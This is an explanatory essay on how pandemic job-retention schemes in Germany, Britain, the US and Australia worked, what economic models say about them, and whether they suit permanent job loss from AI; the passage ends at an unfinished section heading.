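# What Pandemic Job-Retention Schemes Teach About Sudden Job Loss from AI

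## How job-retention schemes work and what the pandemic schemes were

A job-retention scheme is a public programme that pays to keep workers employed when their firm has too little work for them. The firm saves part or all of its wage bill, the workers keep their contracts and most of their pay, and work can resume when business returns. Germany has had such a scheme since 1910. In the spring of 2020, when governments shut shops, restaurants and hotels to slow the spread of COVID-19, almost every rich country expanded an existing scheme or created a new one. According to the OECD's *Job retention schemes during the COVID‑19 crisis* (2021), these schemes supported about 60 million jobs across the organisation's mostly rich member countries at their peak in April 2020.

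If artificial intelligence (AI) removed many jobs within months, could governments repeat what they did in 2020? Kaminska (2026), in the Daily Telegraph column *The world needs AI-furlough to save middle classes*, cited the pandemic schemes as a precedent for state action against mass redundancy and called for an "AI furlough". Under this proposal, a firm that replaced workers with AI would have to give them dividend-paying shares, scaled to their former salaries. Those workers would still lose their jobs, whereas the pandemic schemes were meant to prevent job loss. The rules of those schemes show how far that aim depends on there being a job to go back to.

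### The three types of scheme

Under short-time work, a firm cuts its workers' hours and the state replaces part of the pay for the hours not worked. Furlough covers workers whose hours fall to zero while their contract continues. A wage subsidy pays part of a firm's wage bill whether or not anyone's hours fall.

In a standard short-time work scheme, the firm applies and must show that it qualifies. It pays its staff for the hours they work and passes on public money for the hours they do not, and the workers lose the rest of their pay for those hours. Some countries run similar schemes through the unemployment office. In Spain, according to Hijzen, De Haan-Montes and colleagues, the state pays the workers directly and registers them as jobseekers. The European Commission's *Job retention schemes in perspective* classifies such arrangements separately, as partial unemployment, because workers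 ordinarily need a record of insurance contributions to qualify and are expected to look at other jobs. Workers on ordinary short-time work usually have no duty to search for another job, because their hours are expected to return.

Furlough is cruder than short-time work. A firm with ten staff and half its usual orders can put all ten on half hours under short-time work, but under a strict furlough scheme it must send five home and keep five on full hours. According to the OECD, furlough may be easier to set up quickly and gives firms less opportunity to cheat by misreporting who works part-time, which explains why governments in a hurry chose it anyway. The OECD treats furlough as a form of short-time work, while Eichhorst, Marx and colleagues (2022), in *Job Retention Schemes during COVID-19*, describe it as closer to unemployment benefit, paid straight to the worker, and concede that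 the line is somewhat arbitrary. The British scheme fits the OECD's classification better, since its money went through the employer's payroll.

Under a wage subsidy, a firm whose revenue has dropped by a set amount usually receives money for its payroll and must keep paying its staff. The OECD points out that if the subsidy depends only on the wage bill, the firm has an incentive to claim for all its eligible workers, whether or not they have work to do. Several governments therefore tied the amount to the revenue lost. The Netherlands, for example, covered up to 90% of the wage bill, in proportion to the loss, for firms that expected to lose at least a fifth of their revenue.

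In May and June 2020, across the countries the OECD compared, governments covered 61% of the labour cost of hours not worked for a worker on the average wage. Workers bore 28% through lower pay and entitlements, and firms bore about 7%. The firms' share was zero in many countries but about 25% in Denmark and Japan and 30% in Korea and Lithuania. Low-paid workers did somewhat better than average earners because several schemes had flat payments or a cap on benefits.

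### Kurzarbeit step by step

Kurzarbeit, Germany's short-time work scheme, is the model other European countries copied, and it has the most elaborate rules. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency, explains them to employers in its *Merkblatt Kurzarbeitergeld (Merkblatt 8a)* (2026).

Before it applies, a firm must try to avoid the loss of work by using up its staff's leftover holiday and most of their banked overtime, moving people to busier departments where it can, and producing for stock if that is affordable. If the firm has a works council, an elected body that represents its staff, the council must agree in writing to the shorter hours.

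The firm then notifies the employment agency, on paper or online. The firm states why work has fallen, provides figures that show the drop, and explains why it is temporary. The benefit normally starts no earlier than the month in which the agency receives the notice.

The firm must also pass a size test: in each month of the claim, at least a third of its staff must lose more than 10% of their gross pay. Once the firm passes, workers with smaller losses can draw the benefit too. A department with its own technical management and function counts as a firm for this test, so a slump confined to one part of a large company can qualify. In March 2020 the government lowered the threshold from a third of staff to a tenth.

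Each month the firm works out what every affected employee is due, pays it with the wages, and claims the money back from the agency within three months. The benefit is 60% of the lost net pay, or 67% for workers with a child. Take a childless worker who normally takes home 2,000 euros a month and whose hours the firm cuts in half. The remaining hours bring in roughly 1,000 euros net. The benefit adds 60% of the missing 1,000, or 600 euros, and the worker receives about 1,600 euros for half the usual work. A parent would get 1,670. If the work stopped altogether, the childless worker would be left with 1,200. (The true figure for halved hours is a little above 1,600, because income tax is progressive and half the gross pay leaves more than half the net.)

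In normal times, a German employer also pays all the health, long-term-care and pension contributions for the lost hours, calculated on 80% of the missing gross pay. If the worker in the example earns about 3,000 euros gross, the missing pay is 1,500 euros and the firm owes contributions on 1,200 of it. At combined rates of around 40%, that comes to a little under 500 euros a month.

All these payments are provisional. When the firm stops claiming, the agency asks for and checks a selection of its wage and working-time records before issuing a final decision. Firms that gave false information deliberately or through gross negligence must repay the money, and may face a fine of up to 5,000 euros or prosecution. Under Kurzarbeit, the agency therefore routinely paid first and checked afterwards even before the pandemic made this common elsewhere.

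The agency may also try to find other suitable jobs for workers on Kurzarbeit, and can suspend the benefit of those who refuse without good reason. Formally, finding a worker a new job takes priority over the benefit. Claims are normally limited to 12 months, but the government can raise the limit to 24 by decree when the labour market is in exceptional trouble. Unemployment insurance funds the benefit through a 2.6% levy on pay, split equally between employers and employees.

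The government loosened nearly all of these rules during the pandemic, as the German parliament's research service describes in *Kurzarbeitergeld als versicherungsfremde Leistung?* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). The decree of 25 March 2020, retroactive to 1 March, refunded firms' social contributions in full and let temporary-agency workers into the scheme. For workers who had lost at least half their pay, a law in May raised the benefit to 70% of lost net pay from the fourth month and 80% from the seventh, with seven percentage points more for parents. The income of the worker in the example would have risen from 1,600 euros a month to 1,700 and then to 1,800. Another change let people on Kurzarbeit take a second job without losing benefit, so long as their total income did not exceed their old pay. At first this applied only to jobs in essential sectors. The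 maximum duration eventually reached 28 months.

### The British, American and Australian schemes

Britain had no short-time work scheme to expand. In March 2020 the finance minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, under which the government would pay 80% of a furloughed worker's wages, up to £2,500 a month (Fortune, 2020). Employers chose whom to furlough and claimed the money online from the tax authority, which could check claims against payroll data it already held. Employers did not have to show that they had lost revenue. At first, furloughed workers could do no work for their employer, and each furlough had to last at least three weeks. From July 2020 firms could bring people back part-time and claim for the remaining hours, which in effect turned the furlough into short-time work. The government began to shift costs to employers that August, reversed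 course when infections rose in the autumn, and resumed the shift in July 2021 before closing the scheme at the end of September. In the first months firms furloughed 6 to 8 million staff, according to the Learning and Work Institute's *Next steps for the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme* (2020). The institute also found that 6% of working-age adults in Britain had made new claims for Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, while 16% in the United States had filed for unemployment insurance. Part of that gap arose because many American employers laid off workers they intended to recall, and those workers claimed unemployment benefit, while British workers in the same position stayed on the payroll and were not counted.

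The main American counterpart, the Paycheck Protection Program, was a loan scheme that Congress created in March 2020 for small businesses, broadly those with up to 500 employees. Firms applied to banks for federally guaranteed loans, generally worth two and a half times their average monthly payroll, up to $10 million. The government forgave the debt if a firm spent enough of the money on wages and kept up its headcount and pay. Originally, three quarters of the forgiven amount had to go on payroll, and the rest could go on rent, utilities and mortgage interest. In June 2020 Congress cut the payroll share to 60% and gave firms 24 weeks to spend the money instead of eight. Firms did not have to cut workers' hours, so the programme was in substance a wage subsidy with business support attached. The OECD left it out of its typology because it served only small and medium-sized firms. For the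 United States, it instead listed an older and much less prominent set of short-time work programmes, then operating in 26 states.

Australia's JobKeeper was a pure wage subsidy. From 30 March 2020 it paid employers a flat 1,500 Australian dollars a fortnight for each eligible worker, and employers had to pay the worker at least that much. A part-time worker who had earned 600 dollars a fortnight therefore got a large raise. For a well-paid worker who stayed on full hours, the subsidy cut the employer's wage costs by 1,500 dollars a fortnight. To qualify, most firms had to show or forecast a 30% fall in turnover, or 50% if their turnover was above a billion dollars. Employers paid the wages first, and the tax office reimbursed them monthly. The scheme excluded casual workers with less than a year at the same employer and most temporary migrants. From late September 2020 the government replaced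 the flat rate with two lower rates that depended on hours worked before the pandemic, and it ended the scheme in March 2021.

### From 1910 to 2020

Italy followed Germany with a scheme in 1947, and France legislated for one in 1951. By 2008 eleven of the countries now in the European Union had some form of job retention for recessions, but some schemes were little used in the financial crisis. At its height, short-time work covered 4.3% of employees in Germany and 7.4% in Italy, but only 1.2% in France, where subsidies were low and paperwork took a long time, and almost nobody in Spain. To use the scheme, a Spanish firm had to follow much the same procedure as for a mass dismissal, including at least 15 days of consultation with workers' representatives and approval from the labour authority. Hijzen and colleagues attribute the later French and Spanish reforms to this low take-up and to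 envy of Germany's results.

By 2020 many governments already had a job-retention scheme or a model for one. Spain cut its approval time to at most five days for firms hit by the emergency. The European Commission counts 17 EU countries that already had short-time work or partial unemployment schemes and eight that introduced new ones. The EU lent 19 governments a total of 98.4 billion euros towards the cost. By May 2020 applications covered nearly 42 million workers, about 27% of the EU workforce.

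Applications can overstate use, since a cautious firm may apply for more people than it ends up sending home. But the number of people actually on short-time work in Germany, Italy, France and Spain still reached about 23.5 million at the peak, roughly a quarter of employment, compared with 2.2 million in the financial crisis. In Germany, about a third of employees worked at establishments that used Kurzarbeit, and half of those employees, or a sixth of the total, were on it themselves, according to *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025).

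Average use of the schemes across the OECD then fell quickly, from about 20% of employment in April 2020 to 7% by September, as shops and restaurants reopened. It could fall that fast because the work had stopped due to public health orders or customers staying away, and much of it resumed once customers were allowed, or willing, to return.

### Temporary and permanent loss of work

A temporary loss of work leaves intact the job match, which is the pairing of a worker with a job, including the skills and knowledge that are useful only there. A hotel that closes for three months still needs its receptionist, who knows the booking system and the regular guests. Paying the receptionist for those months saves the hotel the cost of hiring and training a replacement, and the receptionist doesn't have to search for another job. If the hotel has permanently replaced its front desk with software,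 the same payment supports the receptionist's income but preserves a match the hotel no longer needs. It may even do harm if it keeps the receptionist from looking for another job while the old skills are fresh.

The rules of most standing schemes include this distinction. In the comparison by Eichhorst and colleagues, short-time work and furlough both require "temporary economic difficulties", whereas for wage subsidies the difficulties need not be temporary. They conclude that job retention suits short recessions and "reaches its limits in the face of structural change".

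German law is unusually explicit and already allows for automation. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit lists automation among the internal reorganisations that can count as an economic cause of lost work, provided that general economic developments lie behind the change. New software therefore doesn't in itself disqualify a firm whose staff are short of work, but the firm must still show, for the whole period of the claim, some probability of a return to full hours in the foreseeable future. An insurer that automates its claims handling might be able to show this if it needs half a year to move its clerks into other work, but not if it simply needs fewer clerks. Even in the first case, the agency would refuse a claim that rested solely on the insurer's own organisational choices. Entitlement generally ends as soon as a firm decides to close an establishment.

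Italy, Luxembourg and Germany have exceptions. Italy and Luxembourg have versions of short-time work for firms in structural trouble, which must submit a restructuring plan. Germany has a separate benefit, transfer Kurzarbeit, for when the loss of work is permanent. It pays workers while they look for a job elsewhere, usually while they are employed by a transfer company, a temporary employer set up for the purpose.

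Even Germany's ordinary rules allow "temporary" support to be extended. In December 2024 the government doubled the maximum duration from 12 to 24 months, and a decree in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), kept the longer limit in force until the end of 2026. Regensburger Nachrichten reported when the longer limit took effect that firms wanting the extra months must explain why their loss of work is still temporary. The national employers' federation, the BDA, warned in *Kurzarbeitergeld löst keine strukturellen Probleme* (2025) that Kurzarbeit does not solve structural problems and that the unemployment insurance fund had long since used up its reserves. Employers pay half the contributions, so they have a reason to object to the cost, but they also receive the relief, which gives their objection some weight. In 2021 the OECD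 had expected a similar shift towards structural problems, with firms that have lasting problems making up a growing share of a scheme's users as healthy firms leave.

Eligibility for the British, American and Australian schemes of 2020 depended on whether the pandemic had affected the firm, whether its revenue had dropped or, in the American case, whether uncertainty made the loan necessary. Firms did not have to show that each job would return. Governments could omit that requirement because the cause was visible and everyone expected it to pass, and because each scheme had a closing date, although ministers repeatedly moved it. When a firm replaces part of its staff's work with AI, there is no comparable end date, and the employer claiming the money is also the one best placed to judge whether the hours will return.

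## What economic models say about paying to keep jobs

If a job will be worth doing again in three months, the employer already has a reason to keep it open and the worker has a reason to wait. Many firms keep more staff than they need through slack periods without a subsidy, a practice economists call labour hoarding. A public scheme is therefore justified only if firms and workers would preserve too few of these jobs on their own.

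### Why a firm might end a job worth keeping

The simplest reason firms lay off too many workers in a recession is lack of cash. A restaurant that expects to reopen in the spring may be unable to borrow enough to pay its cooks through the winter, even if keeping them would cost less than replacing them. *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs during Recessions?*, a research review by Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre (2022), describes this as probably the most common cause of excessive layoffs in recessions. It cites evidence that American firms with heavier debts cut more jobs than similar firms with less debt when consumer spending fell in 2007–09. In Italy, firms short of cash were more likely to use short-time work, and each subsidised hour saved more jobs in those firms than in others.

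Giupponi and colleagues concede that a government loan might be a more direct solution if a shortage of cash were a firm's only problem. They defend short-time work mostly on practical grounds. An existing scheme can get money into a firm's payroll almost at once, whereas a new loan programme takes time to set up. Firms must also cut hours to get the money, so those with plenty of work have less reason to apply.

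Rigid wages are another reason. Suppose a worker costs 3,000 euros a month and will bring in only 2,600 for the next four months. A temporary pay cut of 400 euros a month would save the job, and the worker might well prefer it to unemployment. But the worker can't easily check whether the firm is really in trouble or be sure the old pay will return, and a collective agreement may forbid the cut. The firm may then end a valuable job over a small shortfall that a subsidy of 400 euros a month would have covered.

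How much a scheme achieves should therefore depend on how easily pay can change. In the model of Brinkmann and colleagues, firms and workers can renegotiate wages after a bad shock. Firms ask for wage concessions when their support runs out. Firms with longer support don't need these concessions, so extending support does more to raise pay than to save jobs. The researchers suggest this may explain why extensions did little for employment in Germany, where firms have more room to negotiate than in Italy.

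The remaining reason is unemployment insurance itself, if firms don't pay the full cost of the benefits their layoffs cause. For example, a worker might still produce goods worth 500 euros in a slack month. If the firm lays the worker off, the unemployment fund pays the worker 1,000 euros, and the firm's later contributions rise by 400. Together, the firm and the worker gain 600 euros from the layoff but only 500 from keeping the job, so they are better off with the layoff (leaving aside the value of free time). The country loses 500 euros of output, and other firms' contributions cover the 600.

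Experience rating is meant to correct this by charging a firm more in later years if it has drawn heavily on a scheme. If the firm in the example had to repay the whole 1,000 euros, the firm and the worker would together gain nothing from the layoff, so the worker would stay.

### How a subsidy distorts hours and hiring

Paying for short-time work can replace the bias towards layoffs with a bias towards shorter hours. In *The Labor Market Implications of Unemployment Insurance and Short-Time Compensation*, which draws on their 1989 article, Burdett and Wright compared two systems in which firms repay only part of the benefits. If only people without work can claim, as was then usual in North America, firms make too many temporary layoffs. If people on reduced hours can claim too, as in Europe, firms keep their staff but cut hours too far.

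The cuts are excessive because the fund pays for idle hours. If it pays 12 euros for each hour not worked, the firm and worker together gain by cutting any hour that would produce less than 12 euros' worth of goods. They would cut an hour that would have produced 10 euros' worth, even though nothing prevented the work. Burdett and Wright conclude that governments should reform the taxes that finance the benefits before they adjust the benefits. A firm that eventually paid for its own claims would have little reason to overuse either scheme.

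Governments can charge firms only so much for the support they use. Support that a firm must repay in full is just a loan, and if the firm must repay it immediately, it isn't even that. Spreading the charge over later years gives firms that are short of cash time to recover, but some will fail before they have paid. Giupponi and colleagues report that European short-time work schemes charge heavy users only slightly more. They also report that firms lay off fewer workers where unemployment insurance is experience-rated, and use less short-time work when the charges for it rise.

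In Braun and Brügemann's model (*Welfare Effects of Short-Time Compensation*, 2014), short-time work makes people substantially better off by offsetting the distortions of unemployment insurance, but only on the further condition that firms have private insurance against bad times. This is hard to reconcile with the Italian evidence, in which firms short of cash gained most. But lacking cash isn't quite the same as lacking insurance, and the Italian gains may have come more from the money itself than from corrected incentives.

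A subsidy can also produce windfalls, which are payments for jobs that would have survived anyway. Niedermayer and Tilly (2016), in *Employment and Welfare Effects of Short-Time Work in Germany*, estimated with a model that the scheme saved one job for every four workers on short-time work in the 2008–09 recession. That ratio alone doesn't make the scheme wasteful, since the other three workers may have needed the income and an employer can spread a cut in hours across many workers to save one job. A wage subsidy that requires no cut in hours is more likely to produce windfalls.

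When job loss is lasting, the most important distortion is that subsidies may keep workers in weak firms and so slow reallocation, the movement of workers from shrinking firms and occupations to growing ones. Unemployment benefits can also slow reallocation, by letting people search less hard, but they don't tie workers to their old employer. In Italy, firms that were less productive than the median before the financial crisis were twice as likely to use short-time work during it. *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work* (Kagerl, 2024) finds that weaker firms were also more likely to use the German scheme in the pandemic, though not in the financial crisis.

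A stronger firm that wants to expand may then have trouble finding staff. Cooper, Meyer and Schott (2017), in *The Employment and Output Effects of Short-Time Work in Germany*, modelled this problem and concluded that short-time work kept unemployment down but reduced output, because productive firms found it harder to fill their vacancies. Researchers measured a similar but small effect in Italian data.

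### Insuring jobs or insuring workers

Unemployment insurance protects workers' income after they lose their jobs, while a retention scheme protects both the job and the income. Giupponi and colleagues compare the two by asking how much good an extra euro does under each, and how much that euro costs the government once people change their behaviour in response.

An extra euro probably does more good when spent on unemployment benefit than on short-time work. The unemployed suffer larger and longer losses of income, and in Germany in 2020 they were more often young or poorly educated and less often had a working partner. Workers on short-time work tended to have higher incomes and better options. But extra unemployment benefit also costs more, because people who receive it stay unemployed for longer. Estimates usually put the full cost of one more dollar of benefit at $1.50 to $2.50. For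 short-time work, the full cost of one more euro was about 1.40 euros in Italy during the financial crisis, and a Swiss study of the same period found that the scheme paid for itself because preventing layoffs saved money on unemployment benefits. These favourable figures may not apply to the pandemic schemes, which covered far more small businesses, whose hours are harder to check.

How long the shock lasts matters more than either figure. German workers who went on short-time work in the financial crisis had recovered their former earnings three years later. In Italy, where the slump lasted longer, workers who had gone on short-time work were still earning 30% less than before, and their earnings were heading towards those of people who had lost their jobs. Giupponi and colleagues conclude that short-time work suits large temporary shocks and unemployment insurance suits lasting ones, and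 that countries should have both.

A government that has both short-time work and unemployment insurance doesn't have to decide in advance whether each loss of work is temporary or permanent. It can start workers on short-time work and move them to unemployment insurance if their jobs don't return. The cost depends on how long they stay on short-time work before moving.

### A break-even example

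The figures in this example are illustrative. A job has fallen idle, and each month there is a chance *p* that the work returns. While the worker waits, the economy loses *b*, the output that worker could on average have produced elsewhere. If the work returns, having kept the worker in the job saves *C*, the combined cost of finding and training a replacement, the worker's own job search, and lost skills.

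One more month of waiting costs *b* and brings a chance *p* of gaining *C*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if

*p* × *C* > *b*, or equivalently *p* > *b*/*C*.

If *b* is half a month's output and *C* is six months' output, the monthly chance of return must exceed 0.5/6, or one in twelve. A monthly chance of *p* means an average wait of 1/*p* months, so the expected wait must be under 12 months. The size of the benefit does not enter the calculation because the benefit moves money from taxpayers to the worker without using up output, although the taxes that finance it may do some damage.

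If *p* is zero, waiting is never worthwhile on these grounds, however valuable the worker's skills were in the old job. Retention schemes are therefore difficult to justify this way for work that AI has removed for good, because nobody will ever receive *C*, even if it is very large.

The rule also suggests why governments lengthen support in recessions. When few employers are hiring, a laid-off worker would probably stay out of work, so *b* is small. If *b* is a quarter of a month's output instead of half, the acceptable wait doubles to 24 months. In a booming labour market, the acceptable wait for the same idle job is much shorter. The European Commission likewise bases its case for retention on severe but short downturns.

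### When nobody knows whether the work will return

In practice, nobody knows *p* when the work stops. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the loss is temporary, in which case the work has a 15% chance of returning each month, and a 30% chance that the loss is permanent. These figures are again illustrative.

Every month without a return is evidence that the loss is permanent. After *n* such months, the probability that it is temporary is

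0.7 × 0.85ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.85ⁿ + 0.3).

It falls to about 47% after six months and 25% after twelve. Multiplying it by 15% gives the chance that the work returns in the following month, for comparison with the 8.3% threshold from the earlier example. The last column below gives the expected net gain from offering support for up to the stated time, with the same *b* and *C*.

| Months without a return | Probability that the loss is temporary | Chance of return in the next month | Net gain from support up to this limit, in months of output per job |
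|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 55% | 8.2% | +0.3 |
| 6 | 47% | 7.0% | +0.3 |
| 12 | 25% | 3.7% | −0.2 |
| 24 | 5% | 0.7% | −1.8 |

Support is worth offering at first, but not worth extending beyond about four months. A six-month limit does almost as well, but a year of guaranteed support lowers output on average. If *b* is only a quarter of a month's output, as it might be in a deep recession, the best limit rises to twelve months.

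The serious drawback of a rigid four-month limit, however, is that more than half of the jobs that would eventually return would not yet have done so. This is the argument for review dates, which, unlike a fixed limit, can separate firms whose jobs are likely to return from the rest. At each review, the firm would have to produce evidence such as new orders, bookings or a reopening date. Support would continue for firms with good evidence and end for the others.

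A firm has little reason to be candid about its prospects if the state pays for everything. Making the firm pay part of the cost helps, because an employer who doubts that the work will return won't want to keep paying. The social contributions that German employers normally owe on lost hours have this effect, and experience rating would too.

In the example, even one month of support is worthwhile only if the initial probability that the loss is temporary is above about 56%. That was easy to believe for a hotel closed by a public health order. An employer who has just installed software to do the work would have to explain why the hours should come back, perhaps because the software needs people to check it or because cheaper service will bring in more customers. Such recoveries are possible, but the longer workers have been idle when the employer offers this explanation, the less an agency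 should trust it.

### The case for retention when the loss is permanent

The break-even rule includes only the gain from restarting the old job. A retention scheme might still help workers move to a different job, mainly by giving them time to find one without becoming unemployed.

Bluedorn, Mondragon and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *The Welfare Implications of Job Retention Schemes*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They first used survey data from 12 European countries between 2003 and 2018 to compare workers' earnings before and after a change of job. People who found work after a year of unemployment earned about 28% less than before if they returned to the same broad occupation, and about 42% less if they changed occupation. People who changed occupation without becoming unemployed earned about 9% more than before. Some of this gap must reflect who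 moves, since a person in work can wait for a better offer, while someone without work may have to take whatever is available. But the figures suggest that a forced change of occupation greatly reduces earnings, and that it matters whether the worker becomes unemployed first.

In the same survey, workers in countries that spent more than the median on job retention were 1.2 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs during recessions, after allowing for other differences. Bluedorn and colleagues treat this as an association, not proof of an effect. That caution seems right, since their measure of retention spending also includes workplace training and apprenticeships.

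They then built a model with two kinds of occupation, routine and non-routine, in which workers are better at one than the other. A firm and a worker set the wage when they first match and never revise it, so some jobs start to lose money when productivity falls. The firm ends those jobs unless a subsidy covers the loss. The subsidy equals the loss, up to a maximum.

When the model was fitted to Britain in the financial crisis, a job-retention scheme halved the rise in unemployment, from 1.6 percentage points to 0.8. Workers gained the equivalent of a permanent 0.06% rise in consumption on average, and the least skilled gained almost 0.15%. When the shock lasted twice as long, the average gain was 0.14% if support continued throughout and 0.07% if it stopped halfway.

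The researchers also modelled a permanent shock, a 2.4% fall in productivity in both occupations, with support for only one period. Unemployment ended up at 6% with or without the scheme, which had only postponed the layoffs. Workers still gained the equivalent of 0.03% of consumption, about half the benefit in the temporary case, because more of them could look for another job while employed. It is unclear how long the support lasted, because the paper defines a period as a year but elsewhere describes ten periods as two and a half years.

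The model gives a reason for temporary support during permanent change, but it relies on conditions that AI job loss may not meet. It assumes that everyone, employed or not, looks for a suitable job in every period, but real workers on nearly full pay may put off searching, particularly if their employer keeps telling them the work will return. The model also assumes that the subsidy goes only to jobs that would otherwise end, so there are no windfalls.

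The size of the shock is a bigger problem. A 2.4% fall in productivity leaves most jobs close to profitable, so a small top-up can keep them going. In the baseline case, the subsidy cost about 0.02% of national output and saved 0.3% in unemployment benefits. A simplified version of the model shows why. If the top-ups that jobs need are spread evenly from zero to a maximum *T*, the average payment is *T*/2. Each job saved also spares the government an unemployment benefit *U*. The government therefore saves money as long as *T*/2 is less than *U*, so the maximum top-up must be below twice the benefit.

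When software takes over a whole job, the top-up needed to keep the worker is the whole wage. Keeping a worker who earns 3,000 euros a month would cost 3,000 euros and might save 1,000 in unemployment benefit. The worker may still be better off looking for a new job while employed, but the government could buy a lot of training or job-search help with the other 2,000. The model's result applies more readily to jobs that AI makes slightly less profitable than to jobs it makes redundant.

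Staying in work may also protect skills. In *Optimal Job Retention*, Challe and Ruland (2026) model workers whose skills deteriorate while they are unemployed. In their model, an employment subsidy can correct a shortage of hiring but causes too many existing jobs to end, and combining it with a retention scheme works better than using the subsidy alone. For a worker whose occupation is disappearing, the argument holds only if the retained job exercises useful skills, which a furlough spent at home does not.

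Sharing reduced hours works only if the remaining tasks can be divided among the staff and leave some useful work for each of them. If AI removes a fifth of the work in an office of ten, the employer can dismiss two people or put all ten on a four-day week. The shorter week spares two people the damage of unemployment. It also spreads the loss, and Giupponi and colleagues note that short-time work is commonly defended as fair for this reason. If the lost hours are never coming back, the shorter week also requires permanently lower weekly pay or a permanent subsidy, and the subsidy would bring the bias towards too few hours with it.

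Spreading layoffs over time might help job seekers who would otherwise compete for the same vacancies. Suppose that 1,000 clerks in a town lose their jobs on the same day and employers there have 100 suitable vacancies a month. Placing them all takes ten months, and the average clerk waits about five and a half. If the layoffs came at 100 a month instead, the same number would find work each month, but hardly anyone would be unemployed for long. When jobs are scarce, one person's extra effort to find work mostly takes a job from someone else, which economists call a rat race. Giupponi and colleagues cite an Austrian study consistent with this. When the government gave one large group longer unemployment benefits, that group searched less and other job seekers found work faster.

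The example assumes a fixed number of vacancies. If employers would create more jobs once they saw 1,000 experienced clerks looking for work, holding back 900 of them would delay those jobs. So the argument for staggered release is strongest in a depressed labour market, and it was weak in the recovery from the pandemic, when American and European employers were struggling to fill posts. Staggered release also doesn't require a public wage subsidy, since longer notice periods would slow the flow of job seekers in much the same way, with the employer paying.

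The final argument is that retention protects demand. Workers who keep their pay keep spending, and those who feel secure may save less as a precaution. But unemployment benefits also support spending, and the people who receive them spend a larger share of any extra money. In German survey evidence from the pandemic, that share was only slightly higher for workers on short-time work than for other employed people. Giupponi and colleagues add that, in simulations, both kinds of insurance have small effects on total demand because recipients are normally a small part of the workforce. Mass displacement could change that. Even then, the argument would support paying people who have lost income, but not specifically through an employer who no longer needs them.

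## Administrative records on speed and coverage

A firm short of cash needs a subsidy to arrive within the next payday or two, however generous it is. In the spring of 2020, the German, American, British and Australian schemes all got money to employers within about six weeks of being announced. They used different channels, and the channel largely determined who could be paid.

| Scheme | Announced | Open to claims | First money | Early volume |
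|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzarbeit (Germany) | 13 March (law allowing looser rules) | Already open | Employers could pay the benefit with March wages and claim it back | Notices for 10.1 million people by 26 April |
| Paycheck Protection Program (US) | 27 March (signed into law) | 3 April | Within ten days of a loan's approval | About 1.7 million loans, worth $342 billion, by 16 April |
| Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme (UK) | 20 March | 20 April | Within six working days of a claim | Claims for 6.3 million jobs by 3 May |
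| JobKeeper (Australia) | 30 March | 20 April | Early May | About 900,000 firms enrolled by late May |

The German and British volumes are not directly comparable because German firms filed Kurzarbeit notices for far more people than the 6 million or so who were on the scheme that April, while British employers were claiming for workers they had already furloughed.

### How the money moved

Germany had the least to set up, because its employment agency already had a procedure and many firms had used it before. According to *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, most comparable countries got their schemes running sooner than Britain did. Eight of the nine countries it examined already had a scheme they could adapt.

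Britain had no such scheme and no plan for the economic side of a pandemic, but it had unusually good payroll records. Since 2013 employers have had to report each worker's pay to the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), on or before payday, so HMRC already knew who worked for whom and what they earned. It accepted claims only for workers who appeared in a payroll return by 19 March, the day before the announcement, so employers could not invent staff in response.

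HMRC's IT staff built the claims service for the UK's furlough scheme in four weeks, whereas a major project normally takes them 18 months or more. In the week of 11 May 2020, HMRC received over 2.5 million claims under the furlough scheme and a separate scheme for the self-employed. It paid 99.5% of furlough claims within six working days. It expected to spend about £53 million running the furlough scheme, roughly 0.1% of the £54.5 billion in claims then forecast.

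HMRC could pay this fast partly because it had little to check. Unlike most of the other countries, Britain did not require employers to show a specified fall in turnover. Nor did it ban redundancies or make employers top up wages, as many of the others did. Officials also skipped the usual cost-benefit analysis and allowed at most 72 hours to check each claim for fraud, which made some fraud likely.

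British employers had to wait a month after the scheme was announced before they could claim. The number of people on payrolls fell by half a million between March and April, but until the money came, employers kept on millions of others who had no work to do. The announcement probably helped, since employers who expected to be reimbursed could pay March wages from savings or credit. Firms with neither still had a problem, and a standing scheme doesn't automatically solve it. Germany had one, but employers there, like those in Australia, had to pay their workers first and wait for reimbursement.

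Australia also had live payroll data, which employers send to the tax office each payday. But the enrolment form for JobKeeper asked employers to estimate how many workers they would claim for, and about 1,000 firms made large errors. Some with a single eligible worker entered 1,500, the fortnightly payment in dollars. These errors didn't affect payments, because employers claimed for named workers in a separate step, but they helped hide how far the Treasury had overestimated demand. In May 2020 the Treasury cut its forecast from 6.5 million workers to 3.5 million, and the expected cost from 130 billion Australian dollars to 70 billion.

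The United States had no comparable federal record. Employers reported total wages to the federal tax service every quarter but named individual workers only once a year. Congress instead distributed the money through banks. Nearly 5,000 lenders took applications in the first round, relying largely on each firm's own documents and declarations. A great deal of money went out within days, but access depended on a firm's relationship with its bank, since many lenders served existing customers first. The budget was also fixed, and the first $349 billion ran out on 16 April, 13 days after applications opened. Firms still in the queue had to wait until lending resumed on 27 April. British and German employers did not have to compete for limited funds, because their schemes paid every valid claim.

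### Why American work-sharing stayed small

American states run their older short-time work programmes, known as work-sharing, through unemployment insurance. An employer cuts the hours of a group of workers, typically by 10% to 60%, and each worker receives the same percentage of their weekly unemployment benefit. For example, a worker who earns $1,000 a week and would qualify for $450 a week if unemployed loses $200 in pay and receives $90 in benefits when their hours are cut by 20%.

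Many employers had never heard of these programmes, and almost half the states did not have one. In states that did, employers had to submit a plan for approval, list the workers, keep up their health insurance and report their hours each week. In normal times the state also charged the benefits to the employer through experience rating. American firms can usually lay people off cheaply.

In 2020 the federal government covered the cost of work-sharing benefits and gave recipients the same $600 weekly supplement as people who were fully unemployed. These terms were generous, but state offices were struggling with record numbers of unemployment claims, and many still processed work-sharing plans by hand. Small firms could also get a forgivable loan that covered full wages. An existing scheme helps in a crisis only if employers know about it and the office that runs it can handle a surge in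 demand.

### Who was missed

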